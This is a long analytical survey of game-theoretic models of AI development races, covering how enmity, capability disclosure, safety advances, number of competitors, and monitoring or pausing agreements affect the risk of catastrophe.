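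The risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, because the teams would be better off not knowing. Whether it is also dangerous for teams to learn about their rivals depends on enmity and µ. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. If every team knows every other team's capability as well, the winner is dangerous whenever the top two are close, even if both are strong. As µ grows, the chance that all the teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, learning about each other's capability reduces the risk if µ is below about 1.67 and increases it above that. At enmity 1, it never reduces the risk.

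In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the first setting, because organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. That is much less true now that companies can compare their released models on the same tests. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that rivals can observe a company's internal capabilities only after a delay, when it deploys them. The real race is therefore probably between the second and third settings, because each company knows its own current capabilities but only its rivals' past ones.

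### When the better team can lose

In this model a team with a score of 1.01 always beats a team with 1.00, so it is an all-pay auction in which teams bid safety instead of money. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They write about two states developing a dangerous military technology, but keep the same payoffs. If one state's score is higher by d, its chance of winning is

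1/(1 + exp(−m × d))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A score lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 73% at m = 5 and 88% at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model turns into that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Two equally capable states show why luck helps. Without it, their lead is zero and so is their safety. With it, a small cut d in one state's safety raises its chance of winning by d × m/4, winning is worth e × s more than losing, and the cut costs d × 1/2 because the state wins half the time. These balance at

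s = 2/(m × e)

At enmity 0.9, safety is 0.22 when m is 10 and 0.56 when m is 4, and the states are completely safe when m is about 2.2 or less. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that more decisive races are more dangerous whenever states don't know their rivals' capabilities. When capabilities are public, they prove only that risk is higher at the decisive extreme than at the random one, though in their simulations risk also rises sharply as races become more decisive.

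Disclosure may show the states that they are far apart in capability, in which case they compete less, or that they are close, in which case both cut safety. The second effect is stronger only in decisive races. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones if the decisiveness m is above 6, and safer if it is below. At m = 6, a score lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time. When the higher score always wins, the risk is 49% in both settings under the original formulas. So for these values secrecy is safer only in a middle range of m, and the case for it is weaker than the original model suggests.

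The states are also less careful if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, because each then controls only part of the risk and leaves some of the safety effort to the other. If both contribute equally to the risk, states that don't know their capabilities choose 55% as much safety at enmity 0.9 as they would if only the winner's tests could cause a disaster. This figure doesn't apply to states that would otherwise have been completely safe.

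Emery-Xu and colleagues use Cold War cases to illustrate the effects of information. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing long-range missiles like sausages, but he offered no proof. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had four. In satellites, by contrast, the Soviet Union was only slightly ahead when it publicly demonstrated its ability by launching Sputnik, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival raced to match it.

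These cases fit the model, but there is only one for each combination of a small or large gap with private or public information, so they are a weak test of it. They also show how hard states raced, rather than how much safety they gave up. The atomic bomb is a closer match. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the United States could forecast its progress quite accurately. It went on to test the bomb even though some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change to rising decisiveness, but the United States had also entered the war by then, so enmity had risen.

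In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that hype about imminent human-level AI could raise the risk, and cited experts who thought it was decades away. Many people in the industry now expect AI that can train its own successor within a year or so. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right that confidence in rapid progress goes with high decisiveness, these forecasts make the race more dangerous and disclosure harder to recommend. This is true even if the forecasts are wrong, because companies choose their safety levels according to what they believe.

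All of this concerns races in which each team chooses once. Secrecy has another drawback if firms can watch each other and slow down in response. Gan notes that in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make such pacing harder to sustain.

### Warnings that speed up a rival

A lab can also reveal its progress without meaning to. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement helped defenders fix the software, but it also showed competitors how good the model was. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has found proof of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish it.

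In Ding's numerical example, 70% of such findings come from labs that have reached an important technical milestone. A rival gains by speeding up if it is more than 60% sure that the lab has reached it, so if every lab published its findings, the rival would always speed up. But advanced labs have more to lose if the rival speeds up, so 18% of them publish, compared with 28% of the others. As a result, exactly 60% of published warnings come from advanced labs. This leaves the rival indifferent between speeding up and not, and it speeds up after 61% of warnings.

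Warnings still make an accident less likely on balance if the lab gets no outside reward for publishing them. To publish, the lab has to check its evidence and risk provoking its rival, and its only benefit is a lower chance of an accident. It will therefore publish only if the defenders' work reduces the risk by more than the rival's haste increases it. This argument fails if the warning protects the lab's own users while the rival's haste endangers other people.

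Rewarding labs for publishing warnings produces more of them, but it also makes the rival more likely to speed up in response to each one. In the example, the reward that lowers accident risk most is about 2.3 times what the lab already gains from the defenders' work. Above 5.6 times, warnings do more harm than good. If labs can choose to warn defenders confidentially instead, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings rather than 61%, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large.

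Ding assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the lab's lead were too large, news of its progress would discourage the rival, as in a race between states when they discover that one is far ahead.

### Desperate laggards

In the cases discussed so far, when capabilities are public, a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that the close race is safer if the rivals are very hostile and the one behind is fairly capable.

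In their model, two states gain knowledge at random over time, moving through three levels. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or (if it has reached the second level) deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but carries a higher risk of a disaster that hurts both states. At the third level, that risk is gone.

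Suppose a laggard at the first level is sure to lose if it waits. Deploying now gives it a 29% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster and a 60% chance of achieving nothing, in which case it loses. Winning is worth 0, losing −e, where e is enmity, and a disaster −1. Waiting is therefore worth −e, and deploying −0.11 − 0.6e. At enmity 0.2, waiting is better (−0.20 against −0.23). At enmity 0.6, deploying is better (−0.47 against −0.60). If the laggard caught up, it could deploy something equally powerful with a disaster risk of, say, 1%, and would also have a decent chance of winning by waiting. So the race becomes safer when a hostile laggard catches up.

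Stafford and colleagues prove a general version for cases where the weaker, better-understood deployment carries little risk, the most powerful one carries a moderate risk, and knowledge grows either slowly or quickly enough. The outcome depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that a laggard's deployment ends the race, in victory or disaster. If this product is high, a gap between the teams is more dangerous than a tie. If it is moderate, the laggard waits and a tie is more dangerous. If it is very low, nobody takes any risk.

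This seems to contradict the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a bigger lead always makes the leader safer. The models differ in what a laggard can do. In Armstrong's, a team that is far enough behind gains nothing by cutting corners. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the leader's lead does not reduce the chance that a laggard's deployment will work, and catching up teaches a state to be safer as well as more powerful. A state in a crisis might well gamble on a weapon it only half understands, but a company far from AGI can't win by deploying early because it has nothing to deploy. Armstrong's model therefore fits the race to build AGI better, and Stafford's fits the race to use powerful AI better. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that people take more risks when they are losing, although the researchers had not planned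 that analysis in advance.

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms deploy too early when the first mover has an advantage, but may deploy too late when they can learn from a rival's experiments.

### When safer technology adds to the danger

Drivers with better brakes may drive faster, which is called risk compensation. The same can happen with AI. For example, training models on human feedback makes them more reliable, but that reliability may encourage labs to release more capable models than they otherwise would. Stafford and colleagues show that in a race, the extra risk-taking can outweigh the improvement in safety.

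In their example with enmity of 0.3, one state starts ahead of the other. The table's first column shows the risk of disaster each time a state deploys its most powerful version. The last column shows the chance that the race ends in disaster, calculated by solving their model with the same numbers. Where there are several equilibria, the table uses the safest.

| Risk per full deployment | What the states do | Overall risk |
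|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits; if it catches up, both deploy fully | 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy fully from the start | 17% |
| 5% | Both deploy fully from the start | 5% |

A safety advance that cuts the risk of full deployment from 22% to 16% more than quadruples the overall risk, because both states then deploy fully. Further advances reduce the overall risk, but even at 5%, the lowest risk the example allows, the race is still slightly more dangerous than it was at 22%.

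This can happen only if the competitors were holding back because of the danger. Hostile rivals hold back only at higher levels of risk, so a safety advance has less restraint to undo. Stafford and colleagues find that at enmity 0.6, safety advances are more likely to reduce the overall risk. They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a partial advance until it is large enough to make a powerful weapon substantially safer, or work on making a weaker version safer instead.

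The advice for AI companies depends on how much they are holding back. Safety work reduces the risk from a model that a company would release anyway. But Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April because of what the model could do, and a partial fix might have persuaded Anthropic, or a competitor with a similar model, to make its model generally available.

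## Shared catastrophe and the number of competitors

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's carelessness is dangerous. But several companies already run powerful AI models at the same time, and a catastrophe caused by any one of them would also harm the careful ones. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studies contests with this shared risk and concludes that two is the most dangerous number of competitors. If so, a merger that reduced the leading AI labs from three to two would make the race more dangerous. Whether the conclusion holds depends mostly on how much the competitors want to win.

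### One threshold for everyone

Each player in Polborn's model chooses how loosely to restrain its version of a technology. An AI company, for example, might choose how much its AI may do without human approval. Looser restraint makes the technology more powerful, but past some threshold it causes a catastrophe. The threshold is the same for every player and nobody knows where it is, so the risk depends only on the loosest player. If no catastrophe happens, the players compete for the prize in a Tullock contest, with looseness in place of effort.

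A catastrophe is worth −1 to every player, losing safely is worth 0, and winning is worth π, which can differ between players. A player with π = 0.5 would accept a higher risk of catastrophe if its chance of winning rose by more than twice the increase in risk. A player with π = 1 would be indifferent between losing safely and a coin flip between winning and catastrophe.

Polborn's example of a very low π comes from the atomic bomb. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, recalled that when he first heard a bomb might make the ocean explode, he thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run any risk of ending humanity, which corresponds to π = 0. He later decided to go ahead if the risk was below about three in a million. Polborn doubts that anyone could have calculated the risk so precisely, and suggests that 1% might have been a more realistic estimate. Someone who would go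 ahead at 1% must have a π of at least 0.01.

Players in this model risk their survival, not money, when they loosen restraint. If any player crosses the threshold, none survive.

### Why everyone matches the most eager player

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, A's level is 20 and B's is 10. The chance of catastrophe is 20%. B's lower level doesn't reduce that chance, because A would cross the threshold first. In a raffle, B wins only a third of the time at 10, but it can win half the time by moving up to 20, at no extra risk. Any player below the top level that cares at all about winning has the same reason to move up, so in any equilibrium without randomizing, all players choose the same level.

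Going above the common level, by contrast, raises the risk for everyone, including the player who does it. The player with the highest π has the most to gain from doing so. If that player is content to stay, all the others are too, and their preferences don't affect the outcome.

For example, if two players in a raffle both have π = 0.1, they can settle on a risk of 2.3%. If one of them has π = 0.5 instead, the lowest risk they can settle on is 9.1%, and the other, more cautious player accepts it. The cautious player's expected payoff is 0.909 × 0.05 − 0.091, or about −0.05, so it would prefer that nobody had developed the technology. It competes anyway, because holding back would leave the risk at 9.1% and reduce its chance of winning.

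These are the best cases. Everyone choosing the loosest level possible is also always an equilibrium, because one player's restraint is useless if the others show none. Polborn concentrates on the safest equilibrium, following the economist Jack Hirshleifer's argument that players will naturally coordinate on it. He also notes that only the safest equilibrium survives if the players move in turn. Companies that choose at the same time and distrust each other could do worse, as in the assurance game.

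### How a small prize can justify a large risk

Let n players all be at the same level, and let P be the chance of catastrophe at that level. If the most eager player loosens its restraint by 1%, its chance of winning rises by r(n − 1)/n² percentage points, where r is the power that measures decisiveness in Tullock's formula. For two players in a raffle, where r = 1, that is a quarter of a point. The benefit is worth π if everyone survives. The cost is that P rises by 1% of itself, and a catastrophe would cost the player 1 plus the π/n it could otherwise expect to win. The benefit and the cost balance when

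P/(1 − P) = r × (n − 1)π/(n(n + π))

The left side is the odds of catastrophe. The fraction on the right measures the pull toward recklessness, which decisiveness then multiplies. (Polborn's general condition allows any beliefs about the threshold. It replaces the odds with the percentage fall in the chance of survival when restraint loosens by 1%.)

Two players with π = 0.5 have a pull of 0.1. The lowest risk they can settle on is 9% at r = 1, 50% at r = 10 and 75% at r = 30. If the loosest possible level is 90, they can't settle on any safer level when r is above 90, even though each would lose twice as much from a catastrophe as it would gain by winning.

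Polborn also plots the case of π = 0.1, where two players run a risk of about 7% at r = 3 and 42% at r = 30. At r = 30, a player whose restraint is 5% looser than its rival's wins 81% of the time. Each player can therefore become the likely winner by adding very little to the risk, but the risk builds up because both can do this repeatedly. Bidders in an all-pay auction outbid each other in the same way. However small the prize, all players choose the loosest level of restraint if the contest is decisive enough, unless loosening restraint has large enough drawbacks of its own to stop them.

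### Are two competitors the worst case?

A lone developer will win anyway, so it has no reason to take any risk. The second competitor creates the danger. A third one changes the pull in two ways:

- A small advantage is less likely to decide the contest, because a player now has to beat two rivals. With r = 1, a 1% loosening adds 0.22 percentage points to the chance of winning instead of 0.25, which is 11% less.
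- Each player has less to lose. The loss from a catastrophe falls from 1 + π/2 to 1 + π/3. For π = 0.5 this is a fall of 7%, but for π = 10 it is a fall of 28%.

So adding a third player reduces the pull when π is 0.5 and increases it when π is 10, as the table shows for the raffle.

| Competitors | Pull (π = 0.5) | Risk | Pull (π = 10) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.100 | 9.1% | 0.417 | 29.4% |
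| 3 | 0.095 | 8.7% | 0.513 | 33.9% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 7.7% | 0.536 | 34.9% |
| 5 | 0.073 | 6.8% | 0.533 | 34.8% |
| 12 | 0.037 | 3.5% | 0.417 | 29.4% |

By the formula, the pull is weaker than with two players only if there are more than 2 + π players. Three are enough if π is below 1. If π is 10, it takes at least 13.

Polborn states the result only for π up to 1 and considers this a mild restriction, because almost nobody would accept a coin flip between winning and a catastrophe. That is convincing if the catastrophe is human extinction. But Polborn also suggests the catastrophe could be something less extreme, such as AI quickly replacing most traditional jobs, and an AI company could easily care more about winning than about avoiding that.

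Hostility also raises π. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues, a player with enmity e has π = e/(1 − e), so π is below 1 only if e is below one half. The enmity of 0.9 that Emery-Xu and colleagues used for two rival states corresponds to π = 9. A third state with that much enmity would make the race more dangerous.

Even when π is below 1, the benefit of a third competitor is small and easy to lose. In the raffle with π = 0.5, adding one reduces the risk from 9.1% to 8.7%. But only the most eager player's π matters, and the newcomer may be the most eager. If the newcomer's π is 0.53 or more, the benefit is gone, and if it is 1, the risk rises to 14.3%. A race with more companies is more likely to include one that is very eager to win, so I would not expect more competitors to make a real race safer, even if everything else in Polborn's model were correct.

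The formula also exaggerates the benefit of extra players in decisive contests, because it accounts only for small changes in restraint. With π = 0.1 and r = 30, it gives a risk of catastrophe of 42% for two players and 21% for ten. But at 21%, one of the ten would clearly gain by loosening its restraint by a tenth, which would raise its chance of winning from 10% to 66% and the risk only from 21% to 23%. With ten players, the lowest risk at which no player gains from such a large change is 34%. Ten players are still safer than two, but by much less than the formula implies.

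The single threshold also means that if one lab's AI is safe at some level of restraint, so is every other lab's, and a tenth lab at the same level adds no risk. This may be roughly right for dangers that come from methods all the labs share. Choi and colleagues point out that most advanced language systems now build on a small number of similar models, so they may have the same flaws. But it is wrong for dangers specific to one lab, such as a training mistake or a theft. If the levels in the raffle with π = 0.5 gave each lab its own independent chance of a catastrophe, the total risk would be 17% with two labs and 24% with three, though the labs might respond by being more careful. In Gan's calibrated examples, where each added lab brings its own danger, total risk rises with every lab from one to five, although each lab may race less hard.

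### Speed or safety from the same budget

Polborn also co-wrote a later paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Resources spent on speed improve the firm's chance of building AGI first. Resources spent on safety delay the firm's AGI but make it less likely to cause a catastrophe.

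Dividing the same total resources among more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous, because each firm devotes a larger share to speed. A firm that slows down to work on safety gives its rivals more time to finish first, and the more rivals it has, the less likely it is to win if it waits. Each firm also cares about its own chance of winning, but the industry as a whole gains nothing from one firm winning instead of another.

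The result from Armstrong and colleagues differs from Polborn's earlier one because extra competitors affect the benefits and costs of carelessness differently in the two models. In Polborn's model, extra players make a small advantage less valuable, while a catastrophe remains just as bad for the player who causes it. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when nobody knows anyone's capability, extra rivals leave the benefit of a small cut in safety unchanged but make a team less likely to win, and so less likely to cause the harm.

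I think the second view better describes the race to build AGI, because a company that never finishes building it can do little damage. The first view fits better once several companies have dangerous systems and are competing for customers, because any one of them can then cause the catastrophe. So a merger that reduces three labs to two could help before AGI and be slightly harmful afterwards.

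### Racing toward something worse than nothing

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, AGI has a positive expected value for the firms until their number exceeds a critical market size. The expected value then becomes negative, but the firms race anyway.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing safely 0 and a catastrophe −1, and there is a 20% chance of catastrophe whoever builds AGI. With two equal firms, each wins safely 40% of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. With four firms it is zero, and with five it is −0.04. Adding firms lowers each firm's chance of winning but not its loss in a catastrophe. In the actual model, the risk also rises as firms join, which lowers the expected payoff further.

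With five firms, all of them would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that quits while the other four continue gets −0.2, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe and can no longer win, so it stays in the race. Dziuda explains in a summary by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that firms suffer from a catastrophe whether they are in the market or not, so "they may as well participate".

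*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the size of the catastrophe does not deter anyone from racing, because it enters every player's payoff whoever deploys first, and so cancels out. If a rival is about to deploy an AI with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and deploying first would carry the same risk, then deploying first adds an 80% chance of winning without changing the risk. The incentive to deploy first is therefore the same whether the catastrophe has a payoff of −1 or −1,000.

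The argument is valid only if holding back would not reduce the risk. In Polborn's model, the players at the top level take the size of the catastrophe into account, because going further would add to the danger. The size of the catastrophe would also matter to a company that believed its rivals would slow down if it did. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach, its rivals should slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off.

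UChicago Harris presents the model as an explanation of why some AI executives warn about catastrophe and call for regulation while investing billions in development. An ordinary prisoner's dilemma also explains this behavior, even if AGI is well worth building, and so could a sincere belief that a rival would be more careless. The behavior is therefore little evidence that the industry has passed the critical size, and the model does not give an estimate of that size.

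### When more resources make firms safer

Whether the industry has passed the critical size matters for policies that restrict computing power. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also reduces the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe if the industry is below the critical size, but increases that chance if the industry is above it.

A plausible reason is that the extra resources make AGI arrive sooner, from one firm or another, which changes what a firm can expect if it takes its time. If the expected value is positive, a firm that spends more on safety will now wait less time for something good, and it may still win, so it has less reason to rush. If the expected value is negative, a firm that waits will face something bad sooner, and it can gain from it only by finishing first, so it has more reason to rush.

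So a limit on computing power could backfire in an industry with few firms, by leaving them fewer resources for safety. It would still delay AGI, which might be valuable if outsiders such as governments or independent researchers used the time well. In an industry with many firms, the limit would delay AGI and make it safer. Dziuda recommends limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. This seems sensible within the model, but increasing the firms' resources would be risky without knowing whether the industry is above or below the critical size.

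### Going down to one

A single developer is safest in both Polborn's model and the later one, but that may not justify merging all the labs. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* argues that teams inside a single project might still race each other, and that regulation could slow several projects without merging them. Competition can also make companies safer, an effect both models leave out. Competing companies have reasons to scrutinize each other's systems, to publish safety research in order to look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Forethought does not know whether these benefits outweigh the pressure to cut corners.

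Choi and colleagues compare two competing firms with two that maximize their joint profit, much as a merged company would. Each firm can deploy its AI now or test it privately first. Deploying early gives a firm a larger share of the market later, but only if its AI turns out to be safe. The advantage is greatest if the rival's AI is safe too, since otherwise there is no rival left to take customers from. This makes similar technologies dangerous, because if one firm's AI is safe, the other's probably is too, which gives each firm more reason to deploy first.

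But similar technologies also let each firm learn from the other's mistakes. If private tests are not very informative, each firm may wait for the other to go first, even when their joint profit would be higher if both deployed at once. A merged company would have no rival to wait for, so in this case competition delays deployment. However, Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe AI after one period, which would not be possible if the AI had escaped human control.

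The risk depends on the kind of competitors as well as their number. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project designed to put safety first could reduce the overall risk, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful. Under Polborn's assumptions, however, a careful newcomer can't make an eager rival more careful by setting an example, because the least careful competitor determines the risk for everyone.

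| Model | Effect of adding a competitor | Assumption behind the result |
|---|---|---|
| Naudé and Dimitri | None, unless the newcomer ties with or displaces the leader | The leader spends everything it expects to win |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Usually more dangerous; sometimes safer if teams know only their own capability | Only the winner's safety level matters |
| Polborn | A second player creates the danger; a third reduces it only if π is below 1 | The loosest player sets the risk for everyone |
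| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More dangerous | Firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety |
| Gan | More dangerous in the calibrated examples | Each lab counts only part of the danger it creates |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The upper limit on how far firms go still applies with more than two firms | Every firm sees immediately when another stops |
| Choi and colleagues | A second firm can make deployment earlier or later | Going first wins customers, but waiting lets a firm learn from its rival |

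## When rivals stop, wait or race on

In most of the models so far, each competitor chooses once and can't revise its choice, but real companies can watch their rivals and respond. This makes mutual restraint possible, because a company that slows down can hope that the others will notice and follow. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when that hope is reasonable.

### How far a fully visible race goes

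Two firms advance their technology at the same steady speed until each chooses to stop. Stopping is permanent, and each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good. The hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet, depends only on how advanced the leader is. It falls to zero once both firms have stopped, so they can safely keep using what they have built.

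Suppose a firm's rival has just stopped. If the firm goes on for another moment, it raises all its future profits by a small percentage, but it also puts all of them at risk. So it should continue as long as

percentage growth in its profits per unit of time > hazard rate

The firm's patience doesn't matter here, because it gains and risks the same stream of future profits.

For example, let two firms divide a fixed total profit. A firm at level x whose rival is at level y gets a share of

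e^(0.2x) / (e^(0.2x) + e^(0.2y))

so a lead of one unit is worth 55% of the market. Let the hazard rate at level t be 0.01t. Under this formula, a firm's profit grows at 0.2 times its rival's share, because that is what it has left to take. When the firms are level, the growth rate is 0.1, and the hazard rate reaches 0.1 at t = 10.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that the race never goes beyond this point. Until then, each firm keeps going to try to pull ahead, but neither succeeds. At t = 10, a firm whose rival stops has no reason to go on alone, so either firm can end the race by stopping. Both know this, so both stop without any agreement or enforcement. A firm would also stop at t = 10 if it wrongly believed at every moment that its rival was about to stop.

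The lower bound is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. In this example it is about t = 5.2, where the firm has 74% of the market and the growth rate of that share equals the hazard rate, at 0.052. A more advanced rival has a larger share to take, which gives the firm more reason to continue, so at least one firm always reaches this level. The total risk of disaster by level t is 1 − e^(−0.005t²), which is 13% at the lower bound and 39% at the upper bound.

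In this example, the firms continue to the upper bound. The table shows what happens to a firm that stops first. For a very patient firm, an outcome is worth roughly the firm's final share times the chance of avoiding disaster.

| First firm stops at | Rival stops at | First firm's share | Chance of no disaster | Share × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 26% | 87% | 0.23 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 38% | 75% | 0.28 |
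| 10 | 10 | 50% | 61% | 0.30 |

Stopping early reduces the danger but lets the rival take advantage, so each firm does better by holding out until 10. They then each have half the market, as they did at the start, so they have run a 39% risk of disaster for nothing. If both stopped at the start, each would get 0.50, but a firm that went on alone to 5.2 would get 0.64, and its rival, having stopped, could not restart. Visibility therefore does not stop the race until 10.

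If the technology were twice as dangerous, with a hazard rate of 0.02t, both firms would stop at 5 and the total risk would be only 22%. A safety advance that halved the hazard rate to 0.01t would therefore raise the total risk to 39%. Stafford and colleagues found the same kind of risk compensation. The example is extreme, though, because progress in it only moves profits from one firm to the other.

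Fudenberg and Koh find that when market shares are very sensitive to a lead, the firms may stop at different times, both before the upper bound. The firm that stops first gives up some of the market because, if it went further, its rival would too.

All of this assumes the danger ends when development stops. If a dangerous AI stays dangerous after its developer stops improving it, a firm that stops still lives with the risk it created. The firm then has reason to stop if the risk is growing fast, but not merely because the risk is already high. Fudenberg and Koh show that a severe but constant risk cannot stop such a race, and that a higher level of risk can prolong it because the firms have less of a future to protect.

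### Slow news and distrust

Suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. A firm that stops first loses ground during the delay and remains in danger because its rival is still advancing. If the average delay is long enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and both may race until disaster strikes. If the delay is shorter, they always stop eventually, but each would rather stop second, so they may overshoot the limit. The overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

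In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, the technology is already so dangerous that each firm would stop immediately if it knew that the other had. The hazard rate is 1, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year if time is measured in years. The firms discount future profits at 10% a year. Stopping together is worth 10 years of current profit to each firm, both racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping alone while the other races forever is worth 0.74. This is an assurance game like the one in the first section. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if news that a rival has stopped takes at least 15 years to arrive on average, so slow news alone is not much of an obstacle to stopping here.

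Distrust is a bigger one. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that its rival is "crazy", meaning that it will never stop. A company certain that the danger is imaginary would behave this way. The next table uses the same numbers, but each firm now thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. The values are in years of current profit.

| Average delay | Stop on the same date as a rational rival | Race on until news of the rival's stop arrives | Stop first and hope the rival follows | Both race forever |
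|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

If proof that a rival has stopped takes three years to arrive, two rational firms can both stop on the same date despite the temptation to wait for proof, because three more years of racing would probably be fatal. With a one-year delay, waiting is safer, so each firm prefers to wait, but if both wait, neither stops and the proof never comes. Stopping first is also worse than racing on (1.07 against 1.18), so every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a three-month delay, stopping first is better than racing forever, because a rational rival will soon follow. The chance that two rational firms race forever is then at most 56%, and it would be below 1% if each thought the other had an even chance of being rational.

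So better monitoring can make things worse before it makes them better. In this example, the harmful range runs from an average delay of about 2.3 years down to about seven months. This range matters only to firms that are at least 88% sure their rival is crazy, because racing is so deadly that even a small chance of stopping together is worth taking. With less extreme numbers, firms need more trust in each other to stop. If the hazard rate is 0.6, the discount rate is 30% and the average delay is one year, two rational firms always race to disaster unless each thinks the other is at least 58% likely to be rational.

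Inspectors would detect some kinds of cheating much faster than this. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a power meter can usually detect hidden training within a day in a data center whose operator claims only to run finished models. The best evasion method still escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, but it needed 93% more computing power. Metering works only in data centers that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint spreads only if a firm learns that its rival has stopped, and finding no training in any known data center does not prove that if the rival may own others.

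### Pausing until safety catches up

AI companies can also pause and start again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a second paper by Fudenberg and Koh, studies this choice. It was written after several heads of AI companies backed calls for a slower pace. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between zero and one. There is no risk while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, there is risk at every moment, even during a pause, until safety catches up.

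In the simplest case, the hazard rate is constant above the threshold. Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.5 a year when it races, and its rival's racing reduces that rate by 0.25. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at 0.25 a year. If both keep pace with safety, which advances at half of racing speed, the rate is 0.125. Racing together therefore adds 0.125 to each firm's growth rate but exposes the firms to the hazard, so both prefer it to keeping pace with safety if the hazard rate is below 0.125.

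A firm that is ahead of a rival that never slows down makes a different comparison. The rival will take the same amount of business from it either way, so racing instead of keeping pace with safety adds 0.25 to its growth. It will go on racing unless the hazard rate is above 0.25. In general, the two cutoffs are

(1 − g) × (own growth − loss to rival) and (1 − g) × own growth

| Hazard rate | What happens in equilibrium | If safety moves at half speed | If safety moves at 0.8 of full speed |
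|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The firms race | below 0.125 | below 0.05 |
| Middle | They may either race or pace | 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| High | Pacing is an equilibrium, but racing no matter what is not | above 0.25 | above 0.10 |

The middle region is another assurance game, in which both firms prefer pacing but neither can bring it about alone. In the low region, both firms race because they profit more when both race than when both pace, even after allowing for the risk. At a hazard rate of 0.12, two firms that both know the danger would accept an 11% chance of disaster every year. An agreement between them would not help, because they count only their own lost profits. Someone would have to make them account for the harm to everyone else.

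Pacing also depends on how far behind safety already is. Suppose safety moves at half speed, the hazard rate is 0.2 and the firms discount profits at 30% a year. Two firms that are level and already above the threshold will pause together only if safety can catch up within about 15 months. Otherwise they would lose too much growth by pausing while still in danger, so they race forever. At a hazard rate of 0.4, they would wait up to 29 months. Letting the gap grow is therefore risky, because firms that would have kept pace with safety from the start may refuse to wait for it later.

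Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. It makes racing less risky, but this effect is weaker than the benefit of letting firms grow faster without racing. Patience can also help, because the highest risks in a race may come later. A higher hazard favors pacing too, so safety work that only makes an overshoot less dangerous could lead firms to race again. In this model, safety work that raises the level of capability firms can safely reach is better.

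When racing is a believable threat, firms can hold each other to a slower pace with a simple rule. Each keeps pace with safety as long as the other does, and races forever if the other ever breaks away. Fudenberg and Koh show that this works if and only if both firms prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing. But cooperation does not always mean safety, because if profits grow fast enough compared with the risk, firms can do better than pacing by taking turns to advance into the danger zone.

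### Models that rivals cannot see

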